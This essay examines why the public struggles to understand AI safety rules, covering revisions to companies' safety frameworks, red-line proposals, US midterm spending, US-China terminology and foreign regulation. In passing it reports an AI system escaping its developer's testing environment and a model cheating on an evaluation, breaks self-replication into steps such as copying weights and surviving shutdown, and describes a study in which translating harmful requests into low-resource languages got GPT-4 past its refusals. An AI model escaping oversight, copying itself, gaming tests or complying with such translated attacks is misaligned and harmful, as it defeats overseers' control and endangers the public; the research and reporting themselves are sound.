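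The company argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Firstpost reported that it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company now promises to follow some of its stricter recommendations only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi wrote that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

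Later events made the rule even harder to follow. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause when its policy did not require it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had given up its 2023 promise, which covered training as well as release, in February. Someone who had learned the 2023 rule and missed that change would naturally think the company was still following it.

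Few people could keep up with changes like these by reading every version. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026. Most readers have to rely on the company's own summary of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested how complete such summaries are by comparing successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, one commitment at a time. The paper counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how strong the duty was.

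In the eight revisions that came with a summary but no marked-up text, Zhu found 392 material changes. The summaries gave no indication of 30% of these changes, and for another 34% they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Across all twelve revisions he compared, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The summaries were less likely to identify a weakened commitment than a strengthened one.

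Companies can change a rule by editing only a few words. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research once referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later version says "from historical rates" instead, with no number or dates, and in its announcement the company described its capability levels as sharpened. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but did not for the February rewrite. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision, and the company's explanation gave no indication of 27 of them.

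These percentages are uncertain because Zhu coded the changes with Anthropic's Claude models, nobody else checked the coding by hand, and the models often disagreed about whether a summary had fully announced a change. The pattern is still a problem under SB 53, because the law requires developers to publish and justify material changes but not to list them. Zhu proposes requiring a list that gives the direction of each change.

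### Turning a short prohibition into a test

One response to this complexity is to write much simpler rules. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on a few international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. One of its examples is a ban on AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign does not endorse this or any other specific prohibition, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

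"No self-replication" is a rule that almost anyone can remember and repeat. But an inspector who had to enforce it would first need to answer several questions:

- Has a model replicated if it copies its weights to another computer, or only if the copy runs there?
- Must it find and pay for the computer itself?
- Must the copy keep running after somebody tries to shut it down?
- How often does it have to succeed before it counts as "capable"?
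- If an engineer tells a model to finish a job by any means, has she authorised it to start copies of itself?

The answers can decide whether a model passes. Suppose replication takes four steps: getting hold of the weights, finding a computer, paying for it and starting the copy. A model that manages each step half the time will complete all four in only about 6% of attempts (0.5^4). Two inspectors could both claim to be enforcing "no self-replication" and still disagree about this model. One who tests only the first step would ban it, while one who tests the whole sequence and sets the limit at 10% would allow it.

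The ban on self-improvement is even harder to apply. Anthropic's models already speed up the research that produces their successors, but people at the company direct that work. A strict reading of "explicit human authorization" might require a person to approve every experiment, while a loose one might let a single approval cover a year of research.

A rule therefore loses some of its clarity as soon as somebody writes the test for it. The campaign's line on cyberattacks, for example, starts as a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. It goes on to specify "autonomous full kill-chain attacks against hardened critical infrastructure targets", which few people outside computer security would understand. The test can also weaken the ban's moral force, because "never" becomes "in no more than 10% of attempts on this test".

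Supporters of red lines can reply that every law has this problem. People understand that murder is forbidden without knowing how courts separate it from manslaughter, and this simple understanding still shapes what they expect and condemn. A short prohibition can also make the test's purpose clear to the people who write it. If a model passed the official test and then copied itself across the internet, the public would know that the test had failed. People can't judge a test this way from a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations, because the threshold doesn't describe an outcome they would object to.

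The comparison with murder is imperfect, because courts have had centuries to decide what murder is and most cases are clear. With self-replication, the disputed cases may come before the clear ones, as models gradually succeed at more of the steps. Governments could agree on the wording of a rule and then accuse each other of breaking it because they test for self-replication differently.

### How much detail do citizens need?

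Drivers obey speed limits without knowing how a speed camera works. Similarly, a citizen might need only four facts about an AI rule: its purpose, what triggers it, what happens once it is triggered, and who checks that it is followed. The two thresholds described above fit into a small table.

| | California's compute threshold | Anthropic's threshold for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To make developers of the most powerful models manage the risk of a catastrophe | To prepare for AI that speeds up its own development |
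| Trigger | A very large amount of computing in training | Anthropic judges that AI has doubled the pace of progress, or soon will |
| Consequence | A developer with over $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it | More security, more monitoring and a risk report with outside review |
| Who checks | The state's Attorney General | Anthropic, and outside reviewers whom it selects with the approval of a trust that helps to govern it |

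Someone who knew these facts could form a reasonable opinion about either rule without reading the formula or the footnotes. She might decide, for example, that a company should not judge for itself whether it has crossed its own line. She would also have noticed the most important revision of 2026 from the summary, because dropping the promise to pause changed the consequence.

But a four-line summary would have missed other changes. When Google DeepMind removed "2x" from its threshold, the company gained more freedom to decide when the threshold had been met, yet the summary would have described the trigger as AI that substantially speeds up research both before and after. The summary also leaves out disputes about measurement, like the one over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

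Someone therefore has to read the full text, compare it with the last version and understand the tests. Citizens can leave this to specialists, as they do with aircraft safety, but that makes the fourth line of the summary the most important. If the only people who check are the developer's staff and reviewers it has chosen, citizens have little reason to trust that the other three lines are still accurate.

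## Who gains when the public does not understand the rules?

Citizens who leave the details of AI rules to specialists need someone to tell them when a rule changes or a company breaks one. Developers, governments, campaigners and journalists are in the best position to do this, but each sometimes benefits from telling people less.

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why most voters won't study the rules themselves. Suppose a voter would be $1,000 better off if the candidate with the better AI policy won, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Finding out which candidate that is would be worth a hundredth of a cent to her and might take an evening. Political scientists call her choice not to bother rational ignorance.

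The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a disclosure rule would cost five developers $100 million each and be worth $4 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $1 billion and the developers would lose only $500 million. But each developer could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, while no adult would spend more than $4 supporting it, and most would leave the work to others.

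Both theories have limits. Some people follow politics because they enjoy it or think they should, and a large group can organise if one rich member pays. Anthropic, itself a developer, has played that role in American AI politics by paying for much of the campaign for stricter rules, so the dispute is not simply between the industry and the public.

### What developers gain and lose by explaining themselves

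A developer that describes its tests in detail may help its rivals. It also takes a legal risk, because California's Attorney General can sue it for breaking a clear promise. A promise that people remember is harder to drop. Anthropic's critics noticed when it abandoned its pledge to pause development, but they might have missed a change to an obscure commitment.

Higher penalties can give companies more reason to word their commitments vaguely. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company that promised a test and skipped it for 90 days could owe up to $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation under SB 53. If it had promised only to "consider" the test, it might owe nothing. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a Commerce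 Department official to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

On the other hand, developers need people to trust them. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), large majorities of Americans thought that a main reason AI companies encourage people to use AI is to give themselves more power. A careful developer can try to win trust by publishing its safeguards. If customers treat silence as a bad sign, the next most careful developer also has a reason to publish, and so on down to the least careful. But this works only if customers, or people they listen to, can tell a strong safeguard from a weak one.

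Large developers do support some disclosure. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, said in September that both they and safety advocates already backed disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the law to require incident reports. *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (Geo News, 2026) reports that he told the BBC a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI. Smith was arguing for global rules, but a listener could easily conclude that no law requires incident reports today, although California and the EU both have laws that do.

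Geo News reports that some people suspect executives of wanting rules that preserve their companies' lead. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a small one, so it has a reason to support a complicated law and less reason to make that law easy to follow.

### What governments gain and lose

President Trump often cites competition with China in opposing state AI laws. In December 2025 he wrote that the US would not stay ahead if 50 states were involved in the rules, and that a company could not be expected to get "50 Approvals" whenever it wanted to do something, according to Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*. California's SB 53, already signed by then, does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The president's argument is therefore more persuasive to people who don't know what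 the law requires.

Unclear rules also leave officials more discretion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the government can use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). If the government published a definition of cooperation, a company could argue that it had met it. Vague rules also make it harder for voters to blame officials who fail to enforce them, and easier for those officials to pass the blame to the companies.

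But Michael has also argued that clear rules would help the government. On 4 November he said that the White House AI task force, of which he is a vice chair, would set out all the laws that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two". He wanted Americans to be confident that the companies would do the right thing. He warned that the alternative was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws that apply*). It is unclear whether the task force met his deadline.

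Michael's list would inform the public and also be an argument against a new law. He had already called existing laws more than sufficient, which Infobae reports he based on his own reading and on what the chair of the Federal Trade Commission had told him. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts are less confident, because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. If the list named these laws without explaining how they apply to a frontier model, people could trust the laws more than they should.

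Officials also disagree among themselves. Mint reported that in May the White House adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order that would have extended government reviews of AI models. The decision surprised and displeased the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff.

### Campaigners and journalists

Campaign groups compete for attention and donations, and a short, alarming message usually attracts more of both than an explanation of a statute. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws. The president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, objected to any attempt to "tie the hands of states". A Republican supporter of the draft, Erin Houchin, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*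 quotes both. A reader cannot learn from either phrase what a state law requires. Only three states now have laws on frontier safety, although others regulate particular uses of AI.

Campaigners also have reasons to be precise, because a legislator who catches a group exaggerating may stop listening to it. When Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that it gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. That omission would matter a great deal to an engineer who discovered that her company had skipped a required test, but most voters would never hear of it.

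Incidents make better news than rules because an attack has a date, a victim and perhaps a culprit, while a rule that everyone follows produces no event. Election coverage also tends to concentrate on the contest. For example, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* names the politicians behind the AI laws of California, Colorado and New York and those who paid to help or defeat them, but does not explain what any of the three laws requires. One article is weak evidence. A better test would be to count how many of the newspapers that covered the Hugging Face attack also explained which incidents a developer has to report.

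The trade press gives more detail, because its readers need it for their work. A journalist or politician can also use an incident to explain a rule. Houchin did this in July, after an advanced AI system escaped its developer's testing environment. In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she argued that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors" and that the FRONTIER Act would make developers more open.

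### Money and messages in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the midterm elections. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The figures below come from a report NDTV Profit published a few days after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation in place of state rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
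| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The main donors to Leading the Future include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that the Public First network's main group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The totals depend on what is counted. Groups on both sides spent about $78.5 million on federal candidates up to 20 October, 74% of it in primaries, according to CNBC figures reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections.

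The win rates are weak evidence of which side persuaded voters, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was over Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost his primary 39% to 35%. Its most embarrassing defeat was in South Carolina, where Republican Senator Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million from a closely linked super PAC, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

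At least one of Leading the Future's first two candidate ads, from December 2025, never directly mentioned AI, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The ad supported Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, calling him a "Trump conservative" and praising his support for American technology investment in the race to beat China. Later ads may have been different. By the summer the network had paid for television ads, text messages and leaflets in 36 races.

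An ad that doesn't mention AI can still influence AI policy. If it helps a candidate win, he may be grateful to the people who paid for it, and other legislators may worry that the same people will pay for ads against them. Neither effect requires voters to know anything about an AI rule. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, argued that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers, as quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Ads don't always secure a candidate's support on policy, though. After the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

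Voters did care about AI. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% described data centres as "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% as a "major" factor. Other reports of the same poll give the subject as AI and data centres, so a voter worried about her electricity bill and a voter worried about biological weapons could have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

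Downs's theory helps to explain why data centres, rather than safety frameworks, became the public issue. A data centre is visible, and its neighbours may pay for it through their bills. Residents also voted directly on whether to restrict data centres in 41 local ballot measures, and sided against the industry in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. A resident who might decide a town vote has a much better reason to read the proposal than someone casting one of ten million votes.

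### Which disclosure rules will survive?

The networks disagreed most sharply about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Most of the binding American rules on frontier AI are state rules on disclosure, so the outcome of this dispute will help determine what the public can read.

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The task force may target laws that force developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Holland & Knight, *What To Watch As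 White House Moves To Federalize AI Regulation*, 2025). If a court found that SB 53 does this, developers could stop publishing their frameworks.

What the task force has done is less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act and that Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. But the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported in June, a month after Colorado's change, that the White House had given no indication of taking a state to court under the order.

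Congress has more power than the president to override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The official summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

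In exchange, the public would get some information that California does not require. Large developers would have to undergo a yearly audit and publish a redacted report of it, and the government would keep a public register of the developers covered. These developers would also have to publish their frameworks, as they do in California. But states probably could not require more, such as a list of every change to a framework.

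The best argument for a single national standard is that people and companies would have only one set of rules to learn. Developers could spend less on comparing state laws and more on safety, and a journalist could explain the rules once for the whole country. Opponents answer that the states acted while Congress did not, and that Congress may be slow to correct a weak federal rule. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that the June draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption of state law made it harmful overall (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

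In November Trahan proposed a compromise that she calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only less protective state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

| Proposal | Which state disclosure rules would survive? | What would the federal rules make public? |
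|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | All that withstand a challenge in court | Nothing new about developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Few or none in the three areas it covers | Frameworks, risk reports, redacted audit reports and a register |
| Trahan's November version | Those more protective than the federal law | Disclosures on AI that helps to build new AI, in addition to the July duties |

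Courts or officials would still have to decide what "more protective" means. Suppose one state required incident reports within 72 hours but kept them confidential, while the federal law allowed 15 days but made them public. Officials could respond faster under the state's rule, but the public would learn less.

### Is the obscurity deliberate?

Someone who benefits from public confusion did not necessarily cause it. If officials and companies were hiding the rules, they would refuse requests for information, and their omissions would usually favour themselves. If the cause were neglect, the rules would be public but unexplained, and officials would also fail to publish information that would help them.

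Some of the evidence points to intent. Officials withheld the federal review framework even after Protect Democracy sued for it, so they cannot simply have forgotten to publish it. The gaps that Zhu found in companies' summaries are more ambiguous. If the gaps were due to carelessness, the summaries should omit weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but they omitted more of the weakened ones. Still, a company could produce the same pattern by advertising its improvements, without meaning to deceive anyone about the rest.

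Neglect better explains much of the rest. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considers onerous, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. That list would have *helped* the administration's campaign against those laws. In Congress, the 269-page June draft became 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". Some incoming Democratic committee leaders are now lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report. None of these people needs the public to be confused, but few have a strong reason to make the rules easier to follow.

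MultiState found that the threat to withhold broadband money led Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had not named the laws that would put the money at risk. A state that can't tell which AI laws count as "onerous" may avoid passing any. The administration therefore gained from the delay in listing those laws, whether or not anyone planned it.

Neglect and rational ignorance are enough to explain why so few people understand rules that are already public, such as SB 53. A legislature could address this by paying someone to explain the law. That would not help with the federal framework, because officials have decided to withhold the text.

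## What stops countries from understanding each other's rules?

People who understand their own country's AI rules may still know nothing about another country's. This matters because a developer's willingness to follow a burdensome rule can depend on what it expects its rivals to do, including those abroad. An American who wants to know which rules bind Chinese developers has to cope with a foreign language, a different legal system and a government that controls the press.

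### Words that change in translation

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing a model from doing harm by accident or through its own behaviour, while AI security means protecting a model, or a country, from attackers. In Chinese policy, *anquan* also covers the security of the state, including the Communist Party's hold on power.

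A remark by President Xi Jinping shows how this can confuse readers. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the state news agency Xinhua reported what he said about AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on Xinhua, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against "safety risks". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which also quotes Xinhua, reports that he wanted them to prevent "security risks". The two versions appear to translate the same sentence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety" in its headline and "security" in the summary underneath.

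A reader may think Xi was proposing joint work on models that escape human control if the translation says "safety", but may think of hackers, stolen technology or political censorship if it says "security". Xi added that AI should always remain under human control, which fits "safety" better, but few people would compare translations closely enough to notice the difference.

Chinese readers can miss distinctions too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal that it would concentrate on crime and national security. Both names usually have the same Chinese translation.

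Specialists who work in both languages can clarify an ambiguous word by adding another. Diplomats may prefer not to, because the ambiguity lets both governments sign a sentence they would otherwise argue about. The governments may then have that argument later, when one accuses the other of breaking its promise.

The English term "superintelligence" is also ambiguous. Researchers have long used it for AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. Trump, who dislikes the name "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and a US order has since adopted his usage. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese government published a nearly identical text the next day, but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On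 AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both.

The two governments also give different accounts of whether they agreed on the term. The White House said both leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* mixes the two meanings. The article uses "SI" for AI in general. It quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". Both mean a future system. The article also quotes President Trump, who is proud that the US leads the world in "superintelligence",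 by which he means today's industry. A reader who knew only Trump's usage would think Ansari wanted to ban chatbots, and could also misunderstand the Statement on Superintelligence.

The choice of term could also affect how the agreement works. The two governments promised to set up a channel for reporting "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. There would be nothing to report yet if "SI" is used in the researchers' sense, but in the president's sense an incident could be anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to the attack on Hugging Face. A definition would solve this, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't even explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

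### What has the US–China dialogue published?

The White House announced in September that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", but the wording in the Chinese version was "in November 2026". *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, later gave the date as the 27th. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government appears to have published an account of it.

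Reports differ on whether this would have been the first meeting. American and Chinese officials discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said four days later that these talks included the first dialogue on AI, according to 第一财经's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US administration planned "inaugural talks" for November.

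Most of what the public knows about the agenda comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. According to Yeni Şafak, he said future talks could cover how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments. He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the meeting in Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

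Bessent also said the presidents had agreed on the use of AI in war, but he described the agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation" should start without a human. If an AI system chose the target for a single drone, the first version would require a person to take part in that decision, but the second might not.

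According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so nobody outside the talks can tell which version the presidents accepted. Voters can hardly punish a leader for breaking a promise whose wording they don't know.

There are good reasons to hold such talks in private. Officials may describe their own countries' accidents more frankly, and an incident channel can work even if few citizens know it exists. But each government could publish its definition of an incident without revealing much else. The two presidents' next chance to explain what they have agreed is probably the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

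### One model under three sets of rules

Countries regulate different things, so a reader who doesn't know this would misunderstand even a perfect translation of their rules. The section on thresholds described a model with 500 billion parameters that took 4.5 × 10^25 operations to train. Suppose its developer earns $1 billion a year and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot in Europe, the US and China.

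The model is above the EU's compute threshold but below the American ones, so the EU's stricter duties apply and the frontier laws of California and New York do not.

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, have been in force since August 2023. They apply once a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, regardless of computing power. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a "security assessment" (the word is again *anquan*) and register with the authorities.

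That assessment mostly covers the content of the model's answers. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens the state or violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial offences and violations of people's rights. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, so a model that gave 50 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 would pass this part of the test. A test for help with biological weapons works differently because a single complete and accurate answer could lead to disaster.

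The table compares the chatbot with a much smaller one and with a retrained version that the developer keeps for its own research.

| Version of the model | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot, 10^24 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | No duties under SB 53 | Security assessment and registration |
| Public chatbot, 4.5 × 10^25 operations | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No duties under SB 53 | Security assessment and registration |
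| Retrained to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, used only inside the company | Probably none until the developer puts it on the market | A published safety framework that covers internal use, and regular risk summaries for the state | None under the rules for public services |

China treats the first two versions alike, although one took 45 times as much computing power as the other. California is the only one of the three jurisdictions to regulate the version that never leaves the company. Some researchers consider that version the most dangerous because an AI that no one outside the company has seen may help build its successor.

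People can easily misread a foreign rule. An American who hears that a Chinese model passed its government's security assessment may wrongly think officials checked whether it could help make a weapon. Someone who reads the assessment questions and concludes that China ignores such dangers would also be wrong. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, although it is guidance rather than law. Readers may also search a foreign rule for the permission they want, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did with foreign guidelines on editing human embryos.

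The exchange of "best practices" that Bessent expects could run into the same problem. Chinese officials could describe testing thousands of answers for banned content, while American officials could describe testing whether a model can break into a network. Both could accurately call this testing before release, so a useful comparison would start with the harm each test is meant to prevent.

### Rival forums

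Governments could agree on common terms in an international organisation, but they have set up several, with different members and purposes.

| Forum | Who takes part? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and campaign groups | Discussing AI policy outside the military |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | A yearly report on the evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects |
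| World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 | Open to governments, with an emphasis on developing countries | Cooperation on AI development, access, rules and technical standards |
| Pax Silica, launched by the US in December 2025 | The US and partners such as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK | Secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other things needed for AI |

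The UN General Assembly created the dialogue and the panel in August 2025. The panel reviews evidence and does not tell governments which policy to adopt. The dialogue has the widest membership, but it excludes military AI, so it could not settle which version of Bessent's agreement on AI in war is correct.

China proposed its organisation in July 2025 and wants the headquarters in Shanghai. It also wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He said this in Shenzhen, during a trip after which he announced joint guardrails with Xi. The two positions are consistent if he objects to global bodies but not to a deal between two governments, but a citizen who heard only one of them would misunderstand American policy.

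Pax Silica is even easier to misunderstand. Its members cooperate on AI, but mainly to protect their supply chains and depend less on China. A country could be an active member with no rules on how developers test frontier models. Voters who hear that their country has joined an international AI partnership may assume that the partnership makes AI safer.

Having several forums can help because a small group of allies can agree faster than 193 governments, and governments that compete for influence have a reason to offer poorer countries training and technology. But each forum needs delegates, and a small foreign ministry may have only one or two people who follow AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, looked at seven leading international initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none.

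### Countries with few experts and little access

Officials in poorer countries often have to judge foreign models that they cannot examine closely. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only about 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. A government without one can rent computing power abroad, but it then depends on a foreign company and on the export rules of that company's government.

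Officials outside the US may find it harder to test AI models in future. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that in November the US began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt. The aim was to keep the chips from Chinese companies that rent data centres in other countries. Singapore is on the list even though it joined Pax Silica. KJZZ reports that Trump also said, on his return from Asia, that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, officials elsewhere will have fewer computers nearby for testing models and fewer engineers who know how to test them.

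Language is a separate problem. The EU publishes its AI Act in 24 languages, while SB 53 and the frameworks of the leading American companies are written in English. Many Zambians can't read these English documents, although their officials can.

She also can't assume that an English safety test shows how a model behaves in Bemba or Nyanja. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, of Brown University, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 520 harmful requests. In English, the model helped with fewer than 1% of them. The researchers then used an online translator to put the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, the model gave harmful help in at least one of these languages. Developers have since improved their models, so the figure shouldn't be applied to current ones. But a promise to test a model for dangerous answers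 still means little to Zulu speakers unless the company specifies which languages it tests.

Richer countries have more ways to learn about AI models. The British institute has tested several companies' models before release, and the American review framework gives federal officials early access. Most governments get access when the public does. They can still learn from other countries' tests if the results are public, so redactions in those reports hurt them more than they hurt a government with its own laboratory.

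### Secrecy and censorship

Governments withhold some information about their rules. Chinese readers, like most Americans, cannot read the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models. The Chinese authorities announce which AI services have registered, and 第一财经 carries several such notices from Beijing and Shanghai. But the authorities do not normally publish assessment results, so an outsider can learn that a chatbot passed but not how well it did or which questions it failed.

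Journalists who ask may not get an answer. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new US-China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman advised him to ask the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将在何时举行？*.

Censorship can also keep people from news about a rule even when its text is public. The VOA article that uses both meanings of "superintelligence" first appeared in Mandarin, but VOA belongs to the US government and China blocks its website. Chinese readers can use special software to get around the block, but this takes effort and can get them in trouble with the police. Most will know the dialogue from Chinese media, which have little freedom to point out that Beijing has published almost nothing about it.

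When AI developers keep their testing secret, outsiders have to guess whether they are following the rules, and may guess wrong. An American developer that can't see how a Chinese rival's models were tested has little reason to expect the rival to follow a burdensome rule, and the Chinese developer has the same doubt about the American one. Secrecy can therefore weaken a rule that both would prefer to keep, even if both are obeying it.

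Publishing the rules would not be enough, because a government could publish a strict rule and quietly exempt its favourite company. Foreign experts would also need to see evidence of compliance, such as inspection results, but they would still need the published rule to know what compliance means.

### What scientists have agreed on

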